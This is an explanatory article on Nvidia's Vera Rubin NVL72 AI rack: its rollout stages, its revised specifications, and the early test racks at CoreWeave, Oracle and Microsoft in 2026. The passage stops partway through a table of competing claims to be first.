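# Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72: the first racks at cloud providers in June 2026 and the rollout that followed

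## How a new Nvidia system gets from the factory to cloud customers

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a computer for artificial intelligence (AI) that fills a tall cabinet, or rack. It holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). The American chip company Nvidia launched it in January 2026 as the successor to a similar rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72. In June 2026 the cloud providers CoreWeave and Oracle showed their own Vera Rubin racks, which were for testing and validation. Nvidia had scheduled production shipments (finished systems for customers' regular use) for the fall. Such gaps are normal for this kind of hardware, and much of the confusion about when a new system "arrived" comes from treating stages months apart as one event.

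### Why AI models need GPUs by the rack

A GPU does many simple calculations at once. This suits a large language model, which consists mostly of big tables of numbers called parameters. To run the model, the GPU multiplies those tables by numbers that represent the text. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the GPU calculates the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. When the finished model answers a question, which is called inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces the answer one token at a time.

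A large model can need more memory than one GPU has. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of chief executive Jensen Huang's March keynote. The GPU also needs room for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. Training takes far more memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a trillion parameters need about 16 terabytes, the memory of 56 Rubin GPUs.

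Engineers therefore split the model across GPUs. Each GPU computes its share of a layer, and the GPUs then exchange partial results before the next layer can start. This happens many times for every token. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks that may sit on any GPU in the group. If the links between GPUs are slow, expensive chips sit idle. When CoreWeave (2025), a company that mainly rents out GPUs, put the first Grace Blackwell racks on sale, it named memory capacity and communication speed between GPUs as limits on the largest models.

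Nvidia joins the GPUs inside one rack with a fast connection called NVLink. A slower network, Ethernet or InfiniBand, joins many racks into a cluster. *Accelerating the Intelligence Age with Azure AI Infrastructure* (Vegas, 2025) lists 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and 400 gigabits per second to the outside for each GPU in the GB200, the first version of Grace Blackwell. The first figure adds up both directions, as the research firm SemiAnalysis points out, and the second is in bits, not bytes. Each GPU therefore has 900 gigabytes per second each way inside the rack and 50 outside it, an 18-fold difference, so it helps to keep as much of a model's internal traffic as possible within one rack.

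This is why Nvidia now sells whole racks. Its first computer for deep learning, in 2016, connected eight GPUs. The next generation connected 16, and Grace Blackwell connects 72. Huang recalled in the March keynote that in "the good old days" he would hold up a single chip when he introduced a new generation; now the name refers to the whole system. On Nvidia's earnings call of 25 February 2026, chief financial officer Colette Kress said Grace Blackwell systems made up roughly two-thirds of data center revenue, which was $62 billion for the quarter.

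Each system name combines the name of the CPU with that of the GPU, in that order. The previous generation used Grace CPUs and Blackwell GPUs, and the new one uses Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. Vera and Rubin are named after the American astronomer Vera Rubin.

### From chip designer to AI developer

Nvidia designs the chips and the rack but has no chip factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors. The GPU is the hardest of these to make. According to SemiAnalysis, a Rubin GPU has two dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory comes from three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

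Server makers then build the racks. The best-known American and Chinese ones are Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, and Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the manufacturing. At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain. A shortage or fault anywhere in that chain can delay finished racks, even when enough GPUs are ready.

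The buyers are mostly cloud companies. Some are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet firms, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta. Others are smaller AI clouds that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. Kress said in February that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers brought in a little over half of Nvidia's data center revenue. Buyers have to prepare their buildings for the new systems. Shilov wrote in *Dell ships first Nvidia Blackwell server racks* that a GB200 rack was projected to draw up to 120 kilowatts, compared with 40 for racks of the previous generation, and warned that clouds might have to redesign their server rooms.

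The chain ends with the companies that develop AI models, most of which rent the systems. Buck reported in *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave*, for example, that the French developer Mistral AI, the Canadian firm Cohere and IBM all trained models on CoreWeave's GB200 racks. Some companies, such as Meta, both develop their own models and install the racks to run them.

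### Six stages, and who announces them

A new generation passes through roughly six stages on its way down this chain. Different companies announce them, and each announcement leaves something open.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually announces it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering samples | Nvidia sends a few early units to chosen customers, who adapt their software and report faults | Nvidia, for instance on an earnings call | Whether the design is final and whether full racks work |
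| Bring-up | Engineers power on a new system and get every part to work together | The cloud or the server maker, often on social media | How many systems exist and how long they run without faults |
| Validation | The rack goes through diagnostics and long test runs | Often nobody; sometimes the server maker or the cloud | How customers' own work will run |
| Production shipments | Server makers deliver finished systems for regular use | Nvidia and the server makers | Whether the racks are installed and working |
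| Preview | A cloud gives selected customers limited access | The cloud | When everyone else can get in |
| General availability | The cloud sells access to any customer | The cloud | How much capacity there is, and where |

These stages can overlap or change order. Every rack needs its own validation, so validation continues as long as deliveries do. A cloud provider can also open a preview on early units, well before production shipments begin, as Microsoft did with the GB200. *Microsoft adopts NVIDIA Blackwell to power the next frontier of AI supercomputing* (MattVegas, 2024) described that preview as limited to select partners, for "co-validation and co-optimization", which meant the partners were helping to test the machine.

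The table has no row for "full production", a phrase Nvidia often uses. It means manufacturing at scale, and it can apply to the chips while the racks are still being tested. The shipping date in the same press release is a better guide to when customers can use a system.

### The GB200 took eight months to spread

The GB200 NVL72 went through all these stages between 2024 and 2025, and its dates show how long the gaps between them can be. Nvidia announced the rack in March 2024. It then asked suppliers for several design changes because the GPUs overheated when 72 of them ran together, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72 GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat*, which relied on a report in The Information.

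Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, made the first claim to a working system on 8 October 2024, when it posted that it was the "1st cloud running" GB200 servers. Neowin's *Microsoft Azure is the first hyperscaler to have NVIDIA's Blackwell system* (2024) reproduced the post. SDxCentral's *Microsoft becomes first cloud to offer Nvidia Blackwell system* reported that Tom's Hardware had found the machine to be a different GB200 rack, not an NVL72, with an unknown number of GPUs. Azure's claim could still be true, since the post didn't mention the type of rack or the number of GPUs.

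In November Dell shipped the first GB200 NVL72 racks, and CoreWeave announced that it was getting one running. Shilov advised readers not to expect many more soon. The GPUs came from an early version of the chip with a low yield, meaning that a large share of those made were unusable. The first units were useful mainly because partners could start tailoring their software. Microsoft opened its private preview on 19 November.

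CoreWeave was the first of the three clouds to announce general availability, on 4 February 2025, about three months after Dell's first shipment. The racks were then available in only one region, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave brings Nvidia GB200 NVL72 instances to its cloud platform* (2025). Azure followed on 18 March. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, followed on 9 July, about eight months after Dell's first shipment, and its *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) listed only one location, in Dallas.

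Manufacturing was slower than the cloud announcements suggest. Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said GB200 shipments began at the end of the first quarter of 2025, weeks after CoreWeave had declared general availability. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), summarizing the Financial Times, attributed the delay to overheating, leaks in the liquid cooling, software bugs and faulty connections between the chips. Both dates can be right if CoreWeave began selling with a small early supply. Buck's post, written some time after the February launch, supports this explanation. In it, he described CoreWeave as bringing the racks online "for customers at scale" and Mistral as just receiving its first thousand GPUs.

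The GB300, a faster version of the same rack, went from first delivery to general availability on AWS in about five months, compared with eight for the GB200. Dell delivered the first one to CoreWeave around the middle of 2025, seven months after its first GB200, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) announced general availability on 2 December. One likely reason is that Nvidia had dropped a planned new board layout and gone back to the GB200's, which suppliers already knew how to build. Vera Rubin keeps the general form of the rack but changes every main chip in it, so neither earlier rollout is an exact precedent.

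### What Nvidia announced before June 2026

Nvidia presented the new rack at its GTC conference in March 2025 as the Vera Rubin NVL144, due in the second half of 2026. The rack has 72 GPUs, each a package of two dies, and the name counted the dies. Blackwell GPUs also have two dies, but Nvidia had counted packages when naming Blackwell racks. Huang apologized for this on stage and said Nvidia would count dies from Rubin on, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. By the launch in January 2026, however, Nvidia had renamed the rack the NVL72. Nvidia's Dion Harris told CRN Asia (*Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026) and other outlets that the company wanted to be consistent with Blackwell. Articles from 2025 about the "NVL144" therefore describe the same machine.

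At that launch, on 5 January at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Nvidia (2026) said that Rubin was "in full production" and that partners would offer products in the second half of the year. It named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale among the first clouds to deploy it. Nvidia had received all six of the system's new chips from the factories, but it expected volume production of the racks only in the second half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) added that the chips were still going through validation.

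Kress told investors on 25 February that the first samples had gone to customers "earlier this week", seven weeks after the claim of full production, and that production shipments remained on track for the second half. On 16 March Nvidia (2026) again used "full production", this time for seven chips, because it had added a processor for fast inference to the lineup. In his keynote that day Huang said that early sampling of Grace Blackwell had been "really complicated" but that Vera Rubin's was going incredibly well. He also said that a first rack was already running at Microsoft Azure, though this was a single early system being started up and tested. He claimed that the supply chain could build thousands of racks a week, which described capacity rather than deliveries.

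On 31 May, at its event in Taipei, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production", a weaker claim than in January and March, when it had said that Vera Rubin was already in full production. Production shipments were still expected to begin in the fall, within the window Nvidia had given fourteen months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia ramps up production of Vera Rubin* (2026) also reported that the first complete systems were expected to ship to customers in the fall. Also on 31 May, Jim Carroll's trade site ran a headline that Dell had shipped Vera Rubin NVL72 racks to CoreWeave. Those were early units for testing, shipped several months ahead of the production systems.

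## What the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes). It has 18 compute trays, each with four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs, and nine switch trays that carry traffic between the GPUs. It has the same number of processors as the Grace Blackwell racks, but nearly everything inside the trays is new.

Nvidia has lowered two of the rack's main speeds since announcing them. Its current specification page lists 1,400 terabytes per second (TB/s) of GPU memory bandwidth and 216 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, down from 1,580 and 260 TB/s in an earlier Nvidia table that appears in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Many articles still quote the older numbers.

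The table below uses the current figures for Vera Rubin. The figures for the older racks come from AWS and from *Vera Rubin*, a detailed SemiAnalysis study of the hardware (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Some of these are single-GPU figures multiplied by 72. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

| Per rack | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 Blackwell GPUs, 36 Grace CPUs | 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 36 Grace CPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs |
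| 4-bit speed without skipping (dense) | 720 petaflops | 1,080 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| GPU memory | 13.4 TB HBM3e | 20.7 TB HBM3e | 20.7 TB HBM4 |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| CPU cores | 2,592 | 2,592 | 3,168 |
| CPU memory | about 18 TB | about 18 TB | up to 54 TB |
| NVLink, both directions | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 18 | 36 |
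| Scale-out network, each way | 28.8 terabits/s | 57.6 terabits/s | 115.2 terabits/s |
| Rack power | 120–140 kW | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |
| Compute tray cooling | 85% liquid, 15% air | 85% liquid, 15% air | 100% liquid |

### Why the Rubin GPU has two NVFP4 speeds

The GPUs do nearly all of the rack's arithmetic, and Nvidia's highest speed figures for them are for NVFP4, its 4-bit number format. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so NVFP4 gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. The result is still imprecise, but many models can be used despite this, and 4-bit numbers take less time to move and multiply than longer ones.

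A Rubin GPU reaches 35 petaflops in this format, 3.5 times as many as a GPU in the GB200. Chu and colleagues attribute the gain to three changes. Rubin has 224 processing units instead of 160, each unit does twice as many 4-bit multiplications per clock cycle, and the clock runs 25% faster. Rubin is about 2.3 times as fast as the GB300's GPU, which was already 1.5 times as fast as the GB200's at 4-bit work, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*. In 16-bit formats, which some training still uses, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200's GPU.

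Nvidia lists each GPU at 35 petaflops for training and 50 for inference. The training figure is "dense", meaning that the GPU carries out every multiplication, while the inference figure is "sparse", meaning that it skips some. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference improvements* also labels the 50 petaflops sparse. The whole rack reaches 2,520 petaflops for training and 3,600 for inference.

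The skipping works well in attention, the step in which a model scores how much each earlier token matters to the current one, because many of these scores are close to zero. According to Nvidia's technical article on the GPU, Rubin first calculates all the scores. It then keeps two out of every four, along with their positions, and does the remaining steps only on those. This roughly halves the work in those steps.

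Earlier Nvidia GPUs could also skip two of every four numbers, but developers had to set half of a model's parameters to zero in advance. That made models less accurate, and most developers ignored the feature. Rubin selects which numbers to skip while the model runs. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip conference, Nvidia said that most models need no changes and that operators can turn the feature on with a setting.

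It is less clear how often a GPU will get near 50 petaflops. Chu and colleagues wrote in February that the speed depends on how many zeros the data contain. They said many engineers were skeptical and the figure might be "purely marketing". They understood the feature to remove only true zeros, which could not hurt accuracy, but at Hot Chips Nvidia described it as skipping values near zero, which could make results less accurate. Nvidia showed test results in which the sparse versions of models scored about as well as the dense ones. It also showed two nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked example.

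Comparisons with Blackwell depend on whether they use sparse or dense figures. Nvidia claims a fivefold gain by comparing Rubin's sparse 50 petaflops with the GB200's dense 10. AWS claimed that its Vera Rubin systems have 2.3 times the GPU compute of the GB300, according to AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026). That matches the ratio of the dense figures, 35 petaflops for Rubin and 15 for the GB300.

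### Vera CPUs and the "75 terabytes" of memory

The Vera CPUs prepare data, hand out work to the GPUs and run ordinary software, such as the programs an AI agent calls during a task. Each has 88 Nvidia-designed cores, compared with 72 in Grace, and each core can work on two streams of instructions at once. Chu and colleagues put Vera's performance at about double Grace's. The connection between a CPU and its two GPUs is also twice as fast, at 1.8 TB/s.

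Each CPU has its own memory, and this explains the figure of 75 TB that often appears in descriptions of the rack. It is the sum of two different kinds:

- 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes (GB) each have 20.7 TB of HBM4.
- 36 CPUs with up to 1.5 TB each have up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also common in laptops and phones.

Only part of the 75 TB is HBM4, and the rest is slower memory attached to the Vera CPUs. Based on the width and speed of its memory connection, one Vera CPU can read its memory at about 1.2 TB/s, while the HBM4 of its two GPUs delivers more than 38 TB/s. The slower memory is useful for data the GPUs don't need at every step, such as the intermediate results of a conversation, kept until the user sends the next message.

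Many racks may have less than 54 TB of CPU memory. Each CPU has eight replaceable memory modules. Chu and colleagues listed 128 GB and 192 GB versions, and only the larger one provides the full 54 TB. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* later described a switch to 96 GB modules, which would leave about 28 TB per rack and reduce the "75 TB" to about 48 TB. The amount of HBM4 would stay the same. The reported reason was cost, since memory had reached an estimated 29% of the price of the rack's parts. Nvidia hasn't confirmed the cut on its specification page, but the page now lists "up to 54 TB", while the earlier table listed 54 TB.

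### The GPU memory is slower than first announced

Nvidia advertised HBM4 bandwidth of 13 TB/s per Rubin GPU in March 2025 and had raised the figure to 22 TB/s by January 2026, mainly because of competition. Chu and colleagues wrote that Nvidia wanted to catch up with a rival GPU from AMD and asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) also described the final increase, at CES, as a response to AMD.

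Each of the GPU's eight memory stacks has 2,048 data connections, so reaching the target of 22 TB/s requires each connection to carry about 10.8 billion bits per second. In February, Chu and colleagues reported that the suppliers were struggling to reach this speed and predicted that the first GPUs would ship with closer to 20 TB/s.

They were right. Nvidia's specification page now lists 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth per GPU, 13% less than the company had announced, and a later version of the page, which marks the rack as "Available Now", has the same number. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced the start of general sales on AWS on 1 December. AiSeek reports that AWS advertises 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300, which has 8 TB/s per GPU, and this also gives 19.2 TB/s. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent comparison of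 the two racks, had calculated a ratio of 2.74 in January, when the target was still 22 TB/s.

Nvidia seems to have been using the lower speed by the time of Hot Chips. At the conference, it gave a total of 800,000 TB/s for a data center whose other figures imply about 40,000 GPUs, or roughly 20 TB/s per GPU. However, its technical article on the GPU gives the speed as "up to 22 TB/s".

Memory speed matters most when a model generates its answer, because the GPU has to read parameters and earlier results again for every token. Reading all 288 GB once takes 15 milliseconds at 19.2 TB/s, compared with 13 at the announced speed and 36 on a GB300. Rubin is still a big improvement on its predecessor, but a smaller one than buyers could expect in January.

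### NVLink doubled on paper, then lost a sixth

The nine switch trays hold 36 NVLink switch chips, twice as many as in a Grace Blackwell rack. Every GPU has a link to every switch chip, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. The switches can also add up partial results from several GPUs, which reduces how much data each GPU has to receive.

As announced, each GPU's 36 links were each to carry 400 gigabits per second in each direction, giving the GPU 1.8 TB/s each way, or 3.6 TB/s in total. For 72 GPUs, that makes 259 TB/s, which Nvidia rounded to 260 TB/s. The specification page now lists 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s for the rack. An Nvidia post dated 21 July still listed 260 TB/s, and the company's Hot Chips talk still listed 3.6 TB/s per GPU.

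Nvidia lists the lower speed without explaining it. The new signaling method may have contributed to it, but this is a guess. Grace Blackwell racks have about 5,000 copper cables between the GPUs and the switches, and Chu and colleagues say these caused reliability problems. Doubling the speed with the old method would have required about 10,000 cables. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia kept the same number of cables but sends data in both directions at once through the same pair of wires. The receiver at each end picks up both the incoming signal and its own chip's outgoing signal, so it has to subtract an exact copy of the outgoing one. If the copy is even slightly late, the link can fail.

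At 3 TB/s, NVLink is still about 1.7 times as fast as in the older racks.

### Network cards and BlueField-4 processors

Traffic leaves the rack through ConnectX-9 network cards. Each card carries 800 gigabits per second, the same as its predecessor in the GB300, but Nvidia now installs two per GPU instead of one. The rack's 144 cards together provide 115.2 terabits per second each way, the figure AiSeek reports for AWS's version.

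This brings the scale-out network closer to the speed of NVLink, so traffic leaving the rack loses less speed than before. NVLink was 18 times as fast as the scale-out network in the GB200 and nine times as fast in the GB300. In Vera Rubin it is 7.5 times as fast, partly because of the NVLink reduction.

Data from a Rubin GPU passes through the CPU before reaching the network cards, as in the GB200. GPUs in the GB300 could send data straight to their network card, which reduced delays, but a Rubin GPU lacks the connections to do this with two cards.

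Each compute tray also has a BlueField-4, a processor that handles storage traffic and security and keeps customers' data separate, so the main CPUs don't have to. Chu and colleagues describe it as a Grace CPU combined with a ConnectX-9 network chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Nvidia says it has six times the computing power of BlueField-3, the version in Grace Blackwell racks.

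A rack at a large cloud provider may not contain any BlueField-4 processors. They are expensive, and Chu and colleagues expected most hyperscalers to replace them with their own hardware or a plain network card, leaving CoreWeave and smaller AI clouds as the main users. Nvidia's specifications include BlueField-4 in the rack's 32.4 TB/s of networking, which is the total for 144 network cards and 18 BlueField-4 processors, counting both directions.

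### Trays without cables, fans or hoses

Cables inside the compute trays were a major source of faults when factories assembled Grace Blackwell racks. Workers had to lay the delicate cables in a crowded tray, and a scratch could ruin a cable. In a Vera Rubin tray, separate modules instead plug into a circuit board that stands across the middle.

To make this possible, Nvidia had to move the network cards from near the back of the tray to the front, next to the sockets. Signals weaken more on a circuit board than in a cable, and fast signals weaken the most, so the cards' fast outgoing signals had needed cables to reach the sockets from the old position. The long stretch is now between the processors and the cards, where each line carries 64 gigabits per second instead of 200. A circuit board can carry signals at that speed if its materials are good enough, and Nvidia had to pay for better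 ones. Chu and colleagues expected faster assembly and fewer defective trays to more than cover the cost.

Nvidia says assembling a compute tray now takes five minutes instead of nearly two hours, though a later Nvidia post gives the time as one minute. Both figures are for a single tray, not a whole rack. Only the trays are "cable-free"; the rack still has 5,000 copper cables, totaling more than two miles, in four ready-made cartridges at the back.

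The tray no longer needs fans because liquid cools every part of it. In the older racks, liquid cooled the main processors and fans cooled the rest. In Vera Rubin, metal plates with liquid flowing through them also cover the network cards and storage drives. The modules plug into a fixed set of channels that carry the liquid, replacing the loose hoses.

Maintenance should be easier too. Staff can swap an NVLink switch tray while the rack keeps running. Nvidia said at Hot Chips that the GPUs can also test themselves during normal work, whereas the previous health checks took a group of GPUs out of service for hours.

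### Power: up to 220 kilowatts per rack

Chu and colleagues put the rack's power draw at 180 to 220 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 140 for the GB200 and GB300 racks. The range reflects two standard settings, which let each Rubin GPU draw up to 2,300 watts for maximum speed or 1,800 for better efficiency. Blackwell GPUs draw 1,000 to 1,400. The higher setting raises the rack's power draw by about 20% but improves performance by clearly less than that, so an operator with a limited electricity supply may prefer the lower one.

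A metal bar carries electricity through the rack at about 50 volts. At that voltage, delivering 220 kilowatts requires a current of 4,400 amperes, so even the bar needs liquid cooling.

Large groups of GPUs also draw power unevenly. During training, thousands of them switch together between calculating and waiting for data, and the resulting power swings strain the data center's equipment and the grid. Vera Rubin's power supplies contain capacitors, which store energy when demand drops and release it when demand jumps. They hold 400 joules per GPU, six times as much as before. The rack's total of 28,800 joules could run it at full power for only about an eighth of a second, so the capacitors can smooth very short peaks but can't provide backup power. At Hot Chips, Nvidia reported that the capacitors cut peak power by 13% in a test of language model training.

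Nvidia uses this smoothing in its claim that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is about 180 kilowatts per rack, leaving nothing for cooling or other equipment, so many of the racks must run below their maximum. According to a footnote on the specification page, the figure assumes the use of MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for sharing power among racks that don't all need their maximum at once. Nvidia says this allows up to 40% more GPUs for the same power. Without that 40% increase, the same building would hold about 29,000.

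### Cooling with water at 45°C

The liquid can enter the rack at 45°C (113°F). Outdoor air in most places is cooler than that nearly all the time, so the data center can cool the water with large outdoor radiators instead of running refrigeration machines called chillers. Nvidia estimates that the electricity saved, compared with water at 35°C, could power up to 10% more racks.

Warm-water cooling predates Vera Rubin. Chu and colleagues note that Blackwell systems already accept water above 40°C and that Lenovo and HPE had earlier offered cooling at 45°C. Most operators of Blackwell racks still design for 20 to 30°C, though a few have gone without chillers even for the GB200. Some operators will keep their chillers with Vera Rubin, for safety or because they have other equipment in the same room.

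Warmer water also has to flow faster to remove the same heat. Chu and colleagues expect the liquid to leave the rack at no more than 65°C. If it enters at 45°C, it can warm by only 20 degrees, and removing 220 kilowatts takes roughly 2.6 liters per second. Water entering at 25°C would need half the flow. Existing pumps may therefore be too small, although Nvidia promises data centers with liquid cooling a "seamless transition". A pumping unit that serves about ten GB200 racks would serve fewer Vera Rubin racks, and Chu and colleagues expect operators to buy larger units.

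### Encryption across the whole rack

A company that rents a rack puts its model and its users' data on someone else's computer. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine could then read it. Confidential computing prevents this by having the hardware keep the data in a protected area that the cloud provider's software and staff can't read.

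Nvidia said in its 31 May announcement that Vera Rubin encrypts data as it moves between the GPUs and CPUs, so the protected area covers all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia calls this the third generation of its confidential computing. Protecting each GPU separately is not enough for a large model, because its parameters and partial results constantly pass between the chips.

Before sending anything, the customer can check the rack through attestation. The chips produce a signed report on their hardware and software, and the customer releases the keys to its data only if the report matches what it expects. Nvidia says this proves that the system is "tamper-proof", which is slightly overstated. Attestation can show that the rack is running the approved software, but that software or the customer's own programs could still have flaws.

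Customers also need their provider to offer the feature. Nvidia named eleven cloud providers that were adopting it, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle were not on the list.

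## Which providers received racks in June 2026, and for what

The Vera Rubin racks that CoreWeave and Oracle showed in June 2026 were for testing, as was one that Microsoft started up in its laboratory in March. Several articles, though, made June sound like the start of large-scale deliveries.

### Dell ships a rack to CoreWeave

News of CoreWeave's rack came out around Huang's keynote in Taipei, which started at 11 a.m. on 1 June in Taiwan, or 8 p.m. on 31 May in California, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). Articles about the announcements therefore carry either date.

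Huang mentioned in Taipei that Dell had shipped Vera Rubin hardware to CoreWeave. Carroll reported on 31 May that Dell had confirmed the shipment and that CoreWeave said it had a "fully working" system. The rack was a PowerEdge XE9812, Dell's version of the NVL72.

CoreWeave (2026) followed with a press release on 1 June, announcing that it had brought up the rack and completed "rigorous system-level validation". The announcement concerned a single rack, which CoreWeave also used to try out its own equipment, including a programmable cooling valve and a controller that collects readings from the rack's sensors.

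At an online event on 30 June, CoreWeave's Harshdeep Banwait said the hardest part of the work was finding out how everything behaved together. The team used a "validation flow" to check that the Vera CPUs worked with the Rubin GPUs, the network cards and the BlueField-4 processors, and that they all acted as one system. SiliconANGLE's *Powering AI agents* (2026) covered the event, with CoreWeave as a sponsor.

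CoreWeave's customers were still at the planning stage. The only customer quoted in the press release, Craig Falls of the trading firm Jane Street, praised CoreWeave's earlier systems and looked forward to faster training on the new one. In a technical post later in June, CoreWeave invited interested companies to request a briefing on capacity and timing.

### CoreWeave's rack probably arrived before 31 May

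Some secondhand reports say the rack arrived on 31 May, one day before CoreWeave declared it validated. According to the most detailed, Mentat's unsigned article *Six hours off the truck* (2026), a Dell truck delivered the rack that day and CoreWeave got it through Nvidia's diagnostics in about six and a half hours. The article also mentions a 147-hour test that every rack must pass before it runs customers' work.

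CoreWeave's announcement was public by 8:27 a.m. New York time on 1 June, when Jain (2026) reported on it for the investor site Stocktwits. A rack delivered on 31 May would have been in the building for a day and a half at most by then, which is too short for a 147-hour test, since that takes more than six days.

If CoreWeave finished the long test before announcing success, the rack must have arrived by about 25 May. Otherwise, CoreWeave had run only the shorter diagnostics by 1 June, and the description "fully validated" was premature.

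An earlier arrival seems more likely. Dell and Huang announced the shipment on 31 May, and a writer could easily have mistaken that for the delivery date. The press release also quoted Michael Dell and Nvidia vice president Ian Buck about work on the rack, and companies usually agree on such quotes some days in advance. *CoreWeave Validates Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack for Production Deployment* (Miller, 2026) put the delivery "around the end of May". CoreWeave's press release gave no date, so "late May" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The six and a half hours could still be correct as the time from unloading to the first passed diagnostics.

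### Oracle shows its rack

Mahesh Thiagarajan, the executive vice president in charge of Oracle's cloud, made Oracle's rack public in June by posting pictures of it. The hardware site Wccftech covered it together with CoreWeave's rack on 17 June. Mujtaba's *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* also describes a CoreWeave video in which three or four people move the rack from a truck into the building.

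Less is known about Oracle's rack than about CoreWeave's. Mujtaba counted Oracle among the first clouds to bring up the system but gave no arrival date or test results. In Taipei, Huang named Microsoft, Dell and CoreWeave as companies with early racks, according to King of Computer Media's *Jensen Huang GTC Taipei Speech Full Recap* (2026). Oracle's rack may have arrived after the speech, or Huang may have left Oracle out.

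The same recap calls the three companies' racks "engineering racks", meaning early units for testing. The phrase may not be Huang's exact wording, since the recap comes from a Taiwanese site that also publishes in Chinese. But it fits what CoreWeave did with its rack, and Mujtaba's description of the racks at CoreWeave and Oracle as "first systems to test and validate".

### "Full production" in May, shipments in the fall

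Nvidia gave different impressions of Vera Rubin's production status on 31 May. Huang said on stage that "Vera Rubin is in full production", according to CRN's *Jensen Huang Uses Computex 2026 To Showcase Nvidia's Next AI* (2026). In its press release, Nvidia wrote that the system was "ramping into full production" and that Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and many Taiwanese firms were in "full-scale production". Near the end, it added that production shipments to customers would begin "this fall".

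These statements are compatible because Nvidia uses "full production" to describe manufacturing, not deliveries. But someone who read only the first paragraphs of the release could easily conclude that customers were already receiving the system in volume.

Shortly before the keynote, ServeTheHome wrote that Nvidia was "not yet shipping Vera Rubin in volume" and that it expected the launch later in the year. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) added "again" to its headline because Huang had already announced production in January and March.

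Other articles blurred the distinction to varying degrees. Carroll wrote that Dell was "now shipping" its racks, in the plural, to CoreWeave and that AI was moving from pilot projects to "full production environments". Miller went further, calling the NVL72 the most powerful AI rack "available on the market" and saying CoreWeave's unit was approved for real customer workloads, although the same article put the broader rollout in the second half of 2026.

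Mujtaba's headline then described two clouds with test racks as "The World's Top Cloud Providers", which were "Now Getting" the system, though the subheading included the words "for validation". Digital Citizen covered the same news a day or so later under the headline *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Systems Are Reaching Major Cloud Providers For Validation*.

CoreWeave had encouraged the stronger reading. In its 1 June release, product chief Chen Goldberg said the company's engineering would let Vera Rubin perform "not just in a lab, but at production scale", when CoreWeave was announcing one rack. As a publicly traded company, it had a financial reason to sound advanced. Jain reported that its shares rose before the market opened that morning, and Mentat put the day's gain at 14%.

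### Microsoft was first to start up a rack

Several companies claimed to be first, and the claims look more contradictory than they are because each one has different qualifiers.

| When | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Microsoft | "first cloud to bring up" a Vera Rubin NVL72 "for validation" |
| 16 March | Microsoft | "first hyperscale cloud to power on" the system, "in our labs" |
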